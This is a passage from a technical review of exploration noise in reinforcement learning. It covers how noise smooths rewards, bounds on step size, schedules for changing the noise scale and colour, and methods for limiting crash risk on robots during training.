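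Smoothing also permits larger learning steps, because a measured slope stays accurate over a longer distance when the reward curves more gently. Near the best mean push, gradient ascent overshoots further with each step if the step size exceeds about 0.12 at σ = 0.1, or about 0.30 at σ = 0.2. For any one-step task with rewards between −R_max and R_max, the curvature of the smoothed reward is at most about R_max/σ², however jagged the original reward was.

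But the smoothed function peaks at a different mean push, because a noisy robot has to leave a margin for error, like the walking robot near the ledge. The best mean push falls from 0.90 at σ = 0.05 to 0.83 at σ = 0.1 and 0.75 at σ = 0.2.

Too much noise can hide the best solution. Suppose a reward of 1 is available only for actions within 0.05 of some target, and a wide range of other actions earns 0.5. At σ = 0.1, a policy aimed exactly at the target lands within 0.05 of it 38% of the time, so unless its misses are also rewarded, it earns less on average than a policy aimed at the middle of the wide range. According to *Mollification Effects of Policy Gradient Methods* (2024), many robotic systems may have no true gradient, and noise allows a learner to make progress anyway, but a large variance smooths away the optimal solution. The paper compares the smoothing to the diffusion of heat,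 and learning a deterministic policy to running that diffusion backwards. The comparison suggests that the last part of training is delicate because a small error in the smoothed function can correspond to a large error in the original.

There is evidence that smoothing helps learning apart from any gain in information. In *Understanding the impact of entropy on policy optimization* (2018), Ahmed, Le Roux and colleagues gave the learner exact gradients, so variance in the gradient estimate couldn't affect the results. They found that a more random policy still led to better solutions overall, but cautioned that the effect depends on the environment.

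Nachum, Norouzi and colleagues claim in *Smoothed Action Value Functions for Learning Gaussian Policies* (2018) that smoothing can remove local minima but never add any. This is true for a single action dimension, but with two or more, smoothing can occasionally create a new local optimum. For example, suppose a narrow ridge climbs steadily from a low, broad hill to a higher one. Smoothing lowers the ridge faster than the hills, which can leave the low hill as a separate peak where a learner gets stuck.

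An off-policy learner can also benefit from smoothing without running the robot at the same noise scale. Na and Lee train a critic whose targets average over Gaussian perturbations of the next action, and estimate the policy's gradient from the critic's values at perturbed actions. Their method performed about as well as DDPG on standard simulated tasks, and better on most of the versions where they rounded the rewards to discrete levels. But the critic has to be accurate across the whole range of actions it averages over, and it has little data for most of that range if the robot's own noise is much smaller than the smoothing scale.

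### Step sizes that follow the noise

Papini, Battistello and Restelli (2020), in *Balancing Learning Speed and Stability in Policy Gradient via Adaptive Exploration*, turned the smoothing effect into a limit on the learning step. Their policy has a mean that is a weighted sum of features of the state. Suppose an update changes the weights by α times the exact gradient. They show that the noisy policy's return can't fall as long as

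α ≤ 2σ²/F,  F = (2φ²R_max/(1−γ)²) × (1 + 2γ/(π(1−γ)))

where φ is the maximum length of the feature vector. The guaranteed improvement is largest at half this limit, and it too is proportional to σ². If σ falls by half and the step size stays the same, an update that was safe may therefore overshoot. Natural-gradient methods compensate for this automatically, because they multiply the gradient for the mean by σ².

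The rule concerns update risk. A larger σ permits larger updates, but the robot collects the data for them while running a noisier policy, and the rule accounts for crashes only to the extent that they lower the reward. The rule also protects the return measured with the noise on, so an update could raise that return and still make the mean policy worse, for instance by teaching the robot to leave a wider margin at the table's edge.

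Papini and colleagues next asked how to choose σ during learning. The obvious method is to treat σ as one more parameter and raise the return by gradient ascent. Noise usually costs something immediately, so this tends to shrink σ too early. They instead look one update ahead. If the next update moves the weights a distance ασ² in the direction of the gradient, the return afterwards will be roughly

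J + ασ² × (length of the gradient)

with J the current return of the noisy policy. Their algorithm MEPG (Meta-Exploring Policy Gradient) adjusts σ to increase this quantity. More noise lowers J, but it lengthens the next step and may also make the gradient steeper.

A one-step task with reward −a² shows how the objective behaves. For a mean action m, the return is −m² − σ², and the gradient has length 2|m|, so the objective is

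−m² − σ² + 2ασ²|m|

More noise increases this when the mean's distance from the optimum, |m|, is above 1/(2α), and less noise increases it when the distance is smaller. The learner therefore explores widely when it is far from the optimum and explores less as it gets closer.

An experiment compared MEPG with three other ways of setting σ on a simulated cart that balances a pole, where the maximum return is 1,000. Each method was tested from starting values of σ = 5 and σ = 0.5, with ten runs of 100,000 episodes. A fixed σ of 5 was too large for the best final performance, and a fixed σ of 0.5 was too small to explore properly. Plain gradient ascent always reduced σ and became unstable, so it needed a tenth of the step size, which slowed learning. Adding an entropy bonus fixed the instability but did not perform significantly better than a fixed σ. MEPG moved σ to an intermediate value from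 both starting points and reached the best performance, although its returns oscillated noticeably.

Papini and colleagues attribute the oscillation partly to errors in estimating how σ affects the gradient. The form of the update may also contribute. Because there is only one σ and the algorithm normalises the size of each change, every update multiplies or divides σ by the same factor, so σ can't settle exactly on a value.

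Their second algorithm, SEPG (Stably Exploring Policy Gradient), adds a guarantee on how much return an update may lose. The user sets the limit, and the algorithm chooses its step sizes so that each update stays within it with a given probability. It updates the mean and σ in turn because the proof doesn't cover changing both at once. It also subtracts an allowance for estimation error from the measured gradient. When that error exceeds the gradient, the learner has to collect more episodes or stop.

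The first test was a one-dimensional linear system with a quadratic cost, starting from σ = 1. With no loss of performance allowed, SEPG lowered σ safely and earned more reward than an earlier method that could not change σ safely. The confidence level was 80% per update, so even this strict version permits some updates to fail. SEPG learned faster under a looser rule, which required only that the policy never become worse than the initial one, and reached optimal performance in a reasonable time.

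On the pole-balancing task, strict limits on how much return each update could lose made learning impractically slow. Papini and colleagues tried limits of 10, 100 and 1,000 points, and made the problem easier by ignoring estimation error. Only the limit of 1,000 led to optimal performance within a reasonable time, and it hardly restricts the updates, since no policy can earn more than 1,000 on this task.

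With φ = 1, R_max = 1 and γ = 0.99, F is about 1.3 million, so at σ = 0.1 the largest step size that guarantees no loss is about 1.6 × 10⁻⁸, many thousands of times smaller than an ordinary learning rate. It is this small because the proof has to cover the worst task consistent with those constants, and real tasks are much milder. The formula's absolute values therefore aren't practical settings, but the proportionality to σ² is still a useful guide for rescaling a step size that already works.

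### Learning a policy that will run without noise

For a robot that will work without noise, σ has to be small enough that the noisy optimum lies close to the noiseless one. Montenegro and colleagues, whose 2024 bound on the gap between the two returns appears earlier, also calculated how many episodes a policy-gradient learner needs to reach a given accuracy. At a fixed σ, it can get within

Δ + 3Lσ√d

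of the best deterministic policy, where Δ is the error from stopping after finitely many episodes and the second term comes from the noise. To make the second term half of Δ, they set

σ = Δ/(6L√d)

The accuracy the engineer wants thus determines the noise. The number of episodes then grows as follows, leaving out logarithms and constants:

| Effect of the action on dynamics and rewards | σ fixed in advance | σ chosen to suit Δ |
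|---|---|---|
| Slope changes gradually | 1/(σ²Δ³) | 1/Δ⁵ |
| Slope is limited but may change suddenly | 1/(σ⁴Δ³) | 1/Δ⁷ |

Estimating the gradient to a given accuracy takes a number of episodes proportional to 1/σ². If the task is already smooth, small noise slows learning only in this way. If it isn't, the learner depends on the noise for smoothness, so the safe step size also shrinks in proportion to σ², and the two effects together increase the number of episodes by a factor proportional to 1/σ⁴. When σ is halved along with the target error, learning takes 32 times as many episodes in the smooth case and 128 times as many in the other, compared with 8 times at a fixed σ.

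Suppose L√d is 100, so noise of σ = 0.1 can change the return by at most 10. For a target error of 5, the rule gives σ ≈ 0.008, which is about a twelfth of 0.1. Learning then takes about 144 times as many episodes as it does at σ = 0.1, even in the smooth case.

The result relies on an assumption called weak gradient domination, which requires that the gradient not be close to zero wherever the return is well below its maximum. The mountain car violates this because small changes to a policy that leaves the motor off earn no reward, so the gradient gives no useful direction. Montenegro and colleagues say their choice of σ proves that a deterministic policy can be learned this way, but that it isn't a practical recipe.

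Much larger noise worked better in their experiments. They trained linear policies on three simulated robots, with 2,000 updates of 100 episodes each, and tried variances from 0.01 to 100 in tenfold steps. The best noiseless policy came from a variance of 1 (σ = 1) on the swimmer and 10 (σ ≈ 3.2) on the hopper and the half-cheetah. On the half-cheetah, if the mean action were near zero, about three-quarters of the draws at σ = 3.2 would fall outside the action limits. These best values are rough because each setting had only five runs, but they show that over a limited number of episodes, the loss from learning slowly can exceed the loss from switching off large noise. *Learning Deterministic Policies with Policy Gradients in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* also found that an intermediate σ worked best on a swimmer with a limit on cost. In that experiment, the noisy and noiseless policies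 differed more in both return and cost as σ grew.

Learning is awkward when σ is small from the first episode. Montenegro, Mussi and colleagues (2025) analyse two alternatives in *Convergence Analysis of Policy Gradient Methods with Dynamic Stochasticity*. One, the Phased Exploration Schedule (PES), lowers σ in phases until it equals the target error, starting each phase from the policy learned in the previous one. In the smooth case, the number of episodes it needs grows as 1/Δ⁵, the same rate as with a small σ throughout. Learning can therefore start with a large σ without worsening this rate, but they don't prove that doing so saves time. Gradient methods that also use second derivatives would improve the rate to 1/Δ⁴.

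The other option is to learn σ by gradient ascent along with the policy. With a fixed minimum σ, the number of episodes grows as 1/Δ³, but the guarantee covers only the best noisy policy. Extending it to the noiseless policy requires assuming that σ ends up no larger than Δ and lowering the minimum σ to match, which brings the rate back to 1/Δ⁵.

In a test on the swimmer task, learning σ worked better than lowering it on a schedule. After 5,000 updates and with the noise off, the learned σ gave an average return of 49.8, compared with about 29 for each of two schedules. Switching off the noise lowered the average return by 1.2 points with the learned σ and did not change it with the schedules. The size of the advantage is uncertain because each method had five runs and the results varied widely. All three methods reached about 61 when the noise was added to the policy's weights instead of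 its actions, so on this task the choice of where to add noise affected the return more than the choice of how to change its scale.

This success seems to conflict with the pole-balancing experiment, in which gradient ascent always shrank σ and learning suffered. The curvature of the return, discussed earlier, may explain the difference. Gradient ascent reduces σ around a local optimum, where noise lowers the average return, but can increase it just short of a better solution, where noise helps. Montenegro and colleagues think that the schedules left the swimmer stuck in a local optimum, and that a learned σ could adapt to escape it. This can happen only if the current noise is already large enough for the sampled actions to reveal the improvement.

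## Should the noise grow, shrink or adapt during training?

The schedules in the swimmer experiment could only lower σ. For PI-SRL, García and Fernández instead recommend starting with a tiny σ and raising it until the policy is good enough or there are too many failures. The two rules suit robots in different situations, and some robots need both in turn.

### What each rule takes for granted

Raising σ suits a robot that already has a safe policy, works near unmapped hazards, and is expensive to repair. The only drawback of starting low is that training takes longer. But the rule uses failures at one σ to predict the danger at the next, and the cart's crash rate rises so steeply that this works only if the increases are small. García and Fernández could safely use tenfold steps because they tested each value in separate simulator runs. On the cart, a tenfold increase from 0.05 would change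 the result from one crash in two years to a crash almost immediately.

An engineer can get an earlier warning by measuring how far the cart wanders. The ends of the track are 6.2 standard deviations of the cart's position from the middle at σ = 0.05 and 3.9 at σ = 0.1. Measuring this takes only a few minutes of running and doesn't require a crash.

Lowering σ during training makes sense when the first policy is poor and early failures do little harm, as is usually the case for an untrained network in a simulator. Large noise early on then does little to worsen performance, and smaller noise later lets the learner refine what it has found. The practice comes from tasks with discrete actions, where the learner picks a random action with probability ε. In *Parameter Space Noise for Exploration*, for example, Plappert, Houthooft and colleagues (2017) lowered ε from 1 to 0.1 over the first million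 steps of their standard Atari learner. Decay was less common for Gaussian noise. *Action Noise in Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Hollenstein, Auddy and colleagues, 2022) reports that the papers that introduced DDPG and TD3 don't mention changing the noise during training, and that most software libraries at the time had no option for it.

On a physical robot with a good baseline policy, a decaying schedule applies the most noise when the robot knows least about the hazards. Raising σ and then lowering it makes more sense if the baseline is safe but far from optimal and the robot can learn about the hazards as it explores. The noise has to start small because the hazards are unknown, and it shrinks again once the policy is close to the optimum, because the harm from noise then outweighs what the robot can still learn from it.

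### How fast to lower it

For a linear system with a quadratic cost, a short calculation gives the best rate at which to shrink the noise. Suppose the learner starts with a controller that keeps the system stable, adds noise of scale σ_t at step t, and updates the controller as it learns. Its regret after T steps is its total cost minus that of a controller that knew the system from the start.

Part of the regret comes from the noise, which adds a cost proportional to σ_t² at each step. The rest comes from the learner's errors about the system. For the cart, the squared error in the estimate of b after t steps is about 0.0025/(σ_1² + … + σ_t²). If σ falls slowly, the sum in the denominator is roughly proportional to tσ_t². Acting on a slightly wrong estimate has a cost proportional to the squared error, because the cost curve is flat at the best controller. Altogether,

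regret ≈ Σ_t (C₁σ_t² + C₂/(tσ_t²)),  t = 1, …, T

The two terms balance when σ_t² is proportional to 1/√t. Both are then proportional to 1/√t, and summing them over T steps gives regret of order √T.

With a constant σ, the noise adds the same amount of regret at every step, so total regret grows in proportion to T. If σ² falls as 1/t, the noise adds very little regret, but the estimate improves so slowly that total regret still grows almost as fast as T. *Naive Exploration is Optimal for Online LQR* proves that, in general, no algorithm can make regret grow more slowly than √T, and *Rate-matching the regret lower-bound in the linear quadratic regulator with unknown dynamics* removes the logarithmic factors from earlier guarantees.

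The noise scale itself falls slowly, as t^(−1/4). Starting from 0.2, it reaches 0.1 at step 16 but 0.02 only at step 10,000. The calculation holds only with a stable starting controller, because without one, deviations can grow exponentially while the learner is still collecting data.

The √T result concerns the average penalty and ignores crashes. Measuring b to within 0.01 takes 25/σ² steps, so the squared noise always sums to 25 and adds about 130 to the total penalty, whatever σ is. If only the penalty matters, the noise should come early, because the learner can then use the information for longer. Suppose half of the 25 comes from about 312 steps at σ = 0.2 and the other half from 5,000 steps at σ = 0.05. The learner will crash about 3.5 times on average, nearly always during the first ten seconds of running. A constant σ of 0.069 over the same number of steps would measure b just as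 accurately, with about a one in a thousand chance of any crash. Steady noise is therefore much safer than noise that starts high, if the policy stays the same during data collection.

### Limits that apply from the first step

Suppose the cart must stay on its track with a stated probability while it learns. With b known to be 1, the rule from Okawa and colleagues permitted σ = 0.32 in the middle of the track for a 99.9% chance of staying on it at the next step. If the engineer knows only that b is at most 3, a push could move the cart three times as far, and the limit on σ drops to 0.11. After 100 steps at that scale, the standard error of b is about 0.05. Allowing for two standard errors, the learner can now rule out b above 1.1, and the limit rises to 0.29.

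The permitted noise therefore grows as the learner finds out how strong its actions are, while the noise worth adding falls as t^(−1/4). A learner that always uses the smaller of the two will raise σ at first and lower it later. On a robot with many unknown quantities, σ would rise for longer than the few seconds it does on the cart.

A limit can also change the best rate of decay. If the reward rises towards the right-hand end of the track, the best policy keeps the cart as close to the end as the limit allows. A learner that is unsure of b has to stay further back, and each additional centimetre of margin loses about the same amount of reward. The loss is then proportional to the error in b instead of its square, and the second term of the formula becomes C₃/(√t σ_t). Balancing the terms gives σ_t² proportional to t^(−1/3) and a regret of order T^(2/3). The noise should decay more slowly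 in this case, and the learner does worse in the long run.

However, obeying the limit can itself provide information, because the cart has to brake harder than usual near the end of the track. The three carts with b = 1, 3 and −1 were indistinguishable under the policy a = −0.1x. If the policy switches to a = −0.5x near the ends, they multiply x by 0.5, −0.3 and 1.3, and the learner can tell them apart without adding noise. If outside disturbances regularly carry the cart into the braking zone, this alone makes the error fall as 1/√t, which brings the regret back to order √T. Schiffer and Janson (2024) proved a √T bound of this kind, up to logarithmic factors, for systems with one state variable and one action in *Stronger Regret Bounds for Safe Online Reinforcement Learning in the Linear Quadratic Regulator*.

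### A large test of decaying noise

Neural-network policies don't satisfy the assumptions behind these rates, so evidence about them has to come from experiments. Hollenstein and colleagues ran the largest, with 14,400 training runs. It covered every combination of six simulated tasks, four off-policy algorithms (DDPG, TD3, SAC and a deterministic version of SAC), two noise types (white Gaussian and Ornstein-Uhlenbeck), five noise scales from 0.1 to 1.7 (for actions between −1 and 1) and three schedules, with 20 random seeds each.

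One schedule kept the noise constant, and the other two reduced it to zero, either linearly or along an S-shaped logistic curve. Those two kept σ fixed, clipped the noise to between −1 and 1, and then multiplied it by a factor β that fell from 1 to 0. At σ = 1.7, more than half of Gaussian draws lie beyond the clipping limits, so most perturbations were +β or −β.

The two kinds of noise also differ in strength at the same σ. With the settings in the study, Ornstein-Uhlenbeck noise starts at zero and adds a random term with a standard deviation of only 0.1σ at each step. Before clipping, the noise's overall standard deviation takes a little over 100 steps to reach σ and would eventually settle near 1.8σ.

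Hollenstein and colleagues mainly measured the noise-free policy's return, averaged over 100 evaluations spread through training, so the result reflects both learning speed and the quality of the final policy. They also measured the noisy policy's return and its state coverage. Coverage is hard to measure when the state has many variables, because dividing the space into boxes and counting the occupied ones takes far too many boxes. An earlier method draws one large box around the data, but it would count two small clusters at opposite corners as nearly complete coverage. Another adds up the variances of the state variables and has the same fault. Hollenstein and colleagues instead measured how much the visited states differ from an even spread over the whole space, using the divergence in both directions. In tests on artificial data with 25 dimensions, this measure fell as expected when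 points piled up at the boundaries, whereas the older ones did not.

Larger σ generally increased coverage (rank correlation 0.56 with constant noise) but lowered the return during exploration (−0.55) and the return of the learned policy (−0.31). The averages hide large differences between tasks:

| Task | Correlation of σ with learned return, constant noise | Variation in learned return due to σ | Variation due to the schedule | Best-ranked σ | Best-ranked schedule |
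|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain car | 0.58 | 26% | 3.2% | 1.7 | logistic |
| Pendulum swing-up | 0.27 | 12% | 0.5% | 0.5 | constant |
| Reacher (robot arm) | −0.56 | 18% | 4.8% | 0.1 | linear |
| Hopper | −0.87 | 66% | 4.5% | 0.1 | linear or logistic |
| Walker | −0.81 | 61% | 1.4% | 0.1 | linear |
| Half-cheetah | −0.35 | 15% | 0.7% | 0.5 | linear or logistic |

Each decaying schedule gave a significantly better average return than constant noise on four of the six tasks. Each also made results more consistent between runs on four tasks, while constant noise did so on none. Hollenstein and colleagues therefore recommend reducing the noise during training. But the schedule accounted for less than 5% of the variation in return on every task, so choosing a suitable σ matters much more.

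Part of the advantage of decay schedules probably comes from adding less noise overall. A linear schedule halves the average perturbation, and the four tasks that benefited consistently were those that did best with small σ anyway. The published comparison averages over all five starting scales, including values such as 1.7 that were far too large for the hopper. Decay makes a bad starting scale less harmful, which is useful when nobody knows the right σ. But the comparison doesn't show that decaying noise is better than constant noise at a well-chosen scale. A fairer test would compare, for example, linear decay from 0.9 with a constant 0.45.

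The type of noise made no significant difference on average. Ornstein-Uhlenbeck noise led to better policies on the mountain car and the hopper, by 0.47 and 0.27 times the standard deviation between runs. White noise was better on the reacher, by 0.87 standard deviations. The type of noise mattered as much as σ on the reacher, but σ mattered more on the other five tasks.

Hollenstein and colleagues base their practical advice on what the task demands. The mountain car and the pendulum have motors too weak to reach the goal directly, so both must first move in a direction that the reward discourages. Such tasks need wide coverage and therefore larger or correlated noise. A walking robot gets its reward at each stride, so it can improve by small local changes and needs less noise. The researchers suggest first finding out whether large or small σ works better for the task. As a default, they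 suggest a σ between 0.1 and 0.9, because results at 0.1 varied greatly between runs. These are sensible starting points, but six tasks are too few to establish general rules.

### Letting a measurement set the noise

A fixed schedule lowers σ even if the learner has made no progress. Adaptive rules avoid this by adjusting σ based on something the program measures.

In SAC, σ usually starts large and falls until the average entropy reaches its target. Hollenstein and colleagues point out that the learner then has to stay about equally random, even after it finds the best policy. Learning σ from the return avoids the fixed target, but on Papini and colleagues' pole-balancing task, the gradient shrank σ too early.

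Plappert and colleagues instead choose how much the noise should change behaviour. They add it to the network's weights at the start of each episode and keep it fixed until the episode ends, so the robot reacts the same way whenever it meets the same state. It is hard to know what a given σ means for a network's weights, and the meaning shifts as training changes the network. Their rule therefore compares the actions of the perturbed and unperturbed policies:

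σ_{k+1} = ασ_k if d ≤ δ, otherwise σ_k/α

Here d is the measured difference in behaviour, δ is the target and α is a number slightly above 1. If the network becomes more sensitive during training, d rises above δ and the noise on the weights shrinks. The size of the change in actions stays near δ, which someone still has to choose. In the tests with DDPG, δ was set to match ordinary action noise of σ = 0.2 for most tasks and σ = 0.6 for tasks with rare rewards.

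On the half-cheetah, this method earned much more reward than action noise, which led the robot to wriggle forward on its back. On most of the other standard tasks it made little difference, and DDPG learned good policies even without noise. In tasks that gave a reward only at the goal, with five runs per method, weight noise was the only kind that solved the mountain car and a pole swing-up task. It didn't help DDPG on a swimmer that had to gather objects, where every method failed. These results support keeping noise consistent within an episode, but they don't show how much the adaptive rule contributed, because there was no comparison with weight noise of fixed σ.

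The rule also doesn't limit the failure risk. Suppose a perturbation changes the slope of the cart's policy from −0.1 to 0. This changes the action by at most 0.1 anywhere on the track, so a rule with δ = 0.1 would accept it and even raise σ. But the cart no longer corrects its position, and outside disturbances alone give it a nearly 20% chance of crashing within 150 steps. With the original slope and white action noise at σ = 0.1, the chance is 0.8%.

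Aroosh and Taitler (2026), in *Model-Driven Policy Optimization in Differentiable Simulators via Stochastic Exploration*, set a separate σ for each step of a plan. In each round, they first run the current policy without noise and compute gradients through the simulator to measure how strongly the total reward depends on the action at each step. They then run the policy again, with the most noise at the steps where the action matters most, and update the policy from this second run.

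The tests used a smaller and a larger version of three planning problems: heating a building, running power generators and releasing water from reservoirs. Each method had 20 runs of 3,000 updates. On the larger heating problem, the adaptive method reached an average return of −2.1 million, while constant noise of σ = 1 or σ = 3 stayed at −5.8 million, no better than using no noise. The adaptive method also did clearly better on the larger reservoir problem. On the larger generator problem and the smaller reservoir problem, its lead over the best constant σ was small compared with the variation between runs.

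It is unclear how much of the gain came from adapting σ, because the adaptive σ could rise to between 9 and 11, while the constant values stopped at 3. Aroosh and Taitler say that larger noise can destabilise learning, but the comparison included no constant σ of about 10, so the heating result could just mean that 3 was too small for that problem.

Their rule would be dangerous on a physical robot. The cart's total future penalty grows with the square of its position, so the penalty depends most strongly on the action near the ends of the track. The rule would add the most noise there, where Okawa and colleagues' method reduces the noise to zero. In a simulator the large noise does no damage, and it helps the learner get past abrupt changes in the reward.

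Another 2026 rule uses the policy's own uncertainty. Gao, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Online Reinforcement Learning via Bidirectional Behavior Prior Distillation*, set the noise scale to the average over the action dimensions of

0.2 exp(−1.5σ_i)

where σ_i is the spread that a SAC-type policy predicts for dimension i. If the spread falls from 1 to 0.1 during training, the noise rises from 0.045 to 0.17. Gao and colleagues describe this as widening exploration when the policy becomes more certain, but their formula adds the noise only to the next action inside the critic's training target, like the second Gaussian in TD3. The robot never executes it.

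In their tests, with ten seeds per setting, this noise worked better than constant-scale Gaussian noise, both in their own method and in ordinary SAC. Linear decay also did worse than the adaptive rule in their method. They suggest that decay removes the smoothing that keeps the critic's estimates stable. This is consistent with the advice to reduce exploration noise, because a program can lower the noise that moves the robot while keeping, or even raising, the noise that smooths its critic.

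### Changing the colour of the noise

A schedule can also change how long the noise pushes in one direction, rather than its size. Two studies from 2026 tested this. López and colleagues based their schedule on the wrist and ankle movements of four infants aged 8 to 30 weeks, measured in 19 video sessions. The noise colour β of these movements (0 for white, 1 for pink) rose with age from about 0.69 to 0.88, so the β of their "baby noise" rises from 0.7 to 0.9 during training.

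They tested baby noise with SAC and TD3 on 12 tasks, with ten seeds each. On a standardised scale where the average over all noise types is zero, baby noise scored 0.21 with SAC, a constant colour of 0.75 scored 0.19, and white noise scored −0.10. With TD3, baby noise scored 0.24 and white noise scored 0.23. Baby noise beat white noise in 56% of the 240 paired runs, which they report as significant. But the evidence is weak, because chance alone would produce a figure between about 44% and 56% in 95% of cases. They also didn't test a schedule in which the colour falls, so any real advantage might come from the average colour instead of its rise.

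To answer that question, López and Cruz tried every combination of seven starting colours and seven final colours between white and red, using SAC on four manipulation tasks with 30 seeds per combination. Of the 49 combinations, 42 changed colour during training. None of these differed significantly in learning speed or final performance from constant noise with the same starting colour. The direction of the change had no effect either. Ending with red noise instead of white changed the average success rate by at most 0.006 on any task. The starting colour mattered only on the simplest task, reaching for a target, where more correlated noise led to faster learning.

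This study is the better evidence on scheduling because it has a larger grid and more runs per setting, and it gives no reason to expect that changing the noise's colour speeds up learning. The result may depend on SAC, though. López and Cruz point out that SAC reduces σ during training, so by the end little noise remains and its colour can have little effect. An algorithm with a constant σ might respond differently.

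The final colour did affect the smoothness of the robot's movements. Exploration was 49% to 60% as jerky when the schedule ended with red noise as when it ended with white, depending on the task. In their abstract, López and Cruz recommend schedules that fade towards red. However, constant red noise was smoother still, with 32% of the jerkiness of white noise on average, compared with 40% for a fade from pink to red and 63% for a fade from white to red. A fade towards red is therefore useful mainly when red noise would hinder early training, as it may when a robot must discover how to grasp.

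Correlated pushes carry the robot further, so smoother noise is not necessarily safer. If the cart's noise changed from white to AR(1) with ρ = 0.9 during training, σ would have to fall to about a third of its original value to keep the spread the same.

### Which tests counted failures

Most of these experiments can't show which way of changing the noise is safest. García and Fernández counted failures during training, but they kept σ fixed within each run, so they didn't test a gradual increase on a single robot. Okawa and colleagues used noise that shrank near danger and checked how often their systems stayed within the limits.

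Among the other studies, Hollenstein and colleagues measured return and coverage, and López and Cruz measured success rates and jerkiness. Plappert and colleagues, Gao and colleagues, and López and colleagues compared returns. Aroosh and Taitler also measured only return, and their noise acted inside a planning model, so it could not damage a machine.

Return reflects some failures, because a hopper that falls ends its episode and earns no more reward. But Hollenstein and colleagues judged learning by tests with the noise switched off, which leave out the falls that the noise caused during training. Two schedules with the same learning curve could therefore differ greatly in how often the robot fell while training. In their results, larger noise made the hopper topple sooner, which reduced coverage and exploration return.

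## How can risk be limited without making the noise smaller?

On the cart, halving σ quadruples the number of steps the learner needs. An engineer can instead keep σ the same and control which perturbations reach the motors. The methods below switch to a safe policy at risky moments, concentrate the noise where the task tolerates it, block unsafe actions, or make the noise change gradually. They require different information in advance, and smoothing the noise can raise the risk of a crash.

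### Handing control to a safe policy earlier

In PI-SRL, the baseline policy takes over only when the nearest stored state is more than a threshold θ away, which may be too late to prevent a crash. García and Fernández (2019), in *Probabilistic Policy Reuse for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, replaced this yes-or-no rule with a graded one. Their algorithm, PR-SRL, computes a risk between 0 and 1 from the distance d to the nearest stored state:

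risk = 1/(1 + exp(−k(d/θ − 1) − 1))

At each step, the baseline acts with this probability. Otherwise the robot executes the stored action plus Gaussian noise at the full σ. (The published formula has the opposite sign on the last 1, but the paper's explanation and results fit the version here.)

The constant k determines how abrupt the handover is. With k = 6, the baseline acts 12% of the time at half the threshold distance, 73% at the threshold and 98% at one and a half times that distance. The last 1 in the formula makes the baseline act earlier. On the helicopter task with k = 12, including it cut the program's exploration in unknown states from 122 to 47 steps per 6,000-step episode, but raised the number of steps on which the baseline acted unnecessarily in known states from 483 to 739.

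PR-SRL also skips PI-SRL's separate cloning stage and starts exploring as soon as it has stored some states.

García and Fernández tested PR-SRL on helicopter hovering and the business simulator, using the values of σ that had given PI-SRL its best returns. There were no crashes or bankruptcies at k = 1, 3 or 6, but some at k = 12. At k = 6, the return was similar to PI-SRL's, and smaller values of k lowered it. Ten runs of 5,000 helicopter episodes without a crash imply a crash rate below about 0.006% with 95% confidence, if the episodes were independent and equally risky. The simulator result is weaker because each run had only 100 episodes.

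A suitable k isn't known in advance, so García and Fernández recommend starting at 1 and raising it until the policy is good enough. Like PI-SRL, PR-SRL depends on a good baseline policy. When the baselines themselves crashed the helicopter, PR-SRL still had failures, but far fewer than PI-SRL.

Like PI-SRL, PR-SRL estimates danger only from how familiar a state is. Pecqueux-Guézénec, Doncieux and Perrin-Gilbert instead estimate whether a safe policy could still recover (*Learning to explore when mistakes are not allowed*, 2025).

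One approach first trains a safety policy in a simulator to bring the system back to a safe region from many different starting states. The policy's critics predict a range of values for how many steps this will take and how close the system will come to failure on the way. Risk is measured as the average of the longest 10% of predicted recovery times, but it is set to its maximum if the system is likely to come too close to failure. The safety policy takes over when the risk exceeds one threshold, and hands control back to the exploring policy when the risk of that policy's next action falls below another.

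The exploring policy starts untrained, so its early actions can be far from sensible. In a simulated task where a cart balances a pole while moving to target positions, each of 12 runs of 500,000 steps had at most 27 failures, and some had none. The policy reached about 70% of its targets, compared with 98% for SAC without protection, partly because some targets were near the ends of the track. On a simulated drone, each of nine runs of a million steps had at most 7 failures, and the success rate was almost as high as without protection.

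The thresholds had a large effect, and the right settings depend on the system. On the pole task, taking over at 70 predicted steps and handing back at 30 was the best compromise. Using 30 for both eliminated failures but left many targets unreached, and using 70 for both caused far more failures. On the drone, equal thresholds were safer than unequal ones.

With the 70 and 30 thresholds, every failure on the pole task happened after the safety policy had taken over. The number of failures also varied with the safety policy's training. One of the four policies allowed none in three runs, while the worst allowed more than 25. In a typical failed episode, the critics disagreed strongly before the failure, which suggests that the safety policy had little training in those states. Pecqueux-Guézénec and colleagues propose using this disagreement as a warning sign.

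PR-SRL is therefore the simpler choice when a reliable baseline exists and distance between states is meaningful. The 2025 method works without a baseline but needs a good simulator and a signal that measures how close the system is to failure. Neither paper tested its method on a physical machine.

### Taking the noise from the demonstrations

Demonstrations can show where a task tolerates noise. If people follow nearly the same path through a gap but vary their path elsewhere, precision probably matters most in the gap. *Towards safe and efficient learning in the wild* (Padalkar, Stulp and colleagues, 2025) uses this variation to control how widely a robot explores.

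From the demonstrations, their program learns a mean path and a variance v at each moment. A reinforcement-learning policy then proposes a position ξ, including its exploration noise. For a single coordinate at a single moment, leaving out a regularisation term, the robot's target position is

m + (ξ − m) × βv/(1 + βv)

where m is the demonstrated mean and β is a constant. Take β = 1. Where the demonstrations have a standard deviation of 1, the target moves halfway from the mean to the proposal. Where they have a standard deviation of 0.1, it moves only 1% of the way. The same noise in the proposal therefore moves the robot a lot in one place and hardly at all in another. The full method also links neighbouring moments, which keeps the path smooth, and solves a small optimisation problem at each step to keep the target within linear limits set by the engineer.

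Padalkar and colleagues tested their method on a simulated robot that had to pass through a narrow gap. After nine demonstrations, they put an obstacle in the robot's path and declared part of the area off limits. They compared their method with a learner that corrected the demonstrated path using equal noise in every direction, with and without a filter to block unsafe moves.

With the method, the robot reached the goal from the first episodes onwards and never hit a wall or entered the forbidden area, although the program had no explicit description of the walls. The filter also prevented both kinds of violation, but it needed that description. Learning with the filter was unstable because the equal noise often left the robot stuck in the gap. Without the filter, the robot had many collisions.

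The next experiment used a torque-controlled arm with seven joints at the German Aerospace Center (DLR), which had to plug in a BNC connector, a cable connector that locks with a twist. A path learned from five demonstrations wasn't enough, because it didn't account for contact forces and small errors in the arm's position. With sideways deviations limited to 0.002 (presumably metres, so 2 mm), the arm learned the task in about 45 episodes on average, and the contact forces fell. No comparison method was tested on the real arm, so the evidence on relative safety comes from the simulation.

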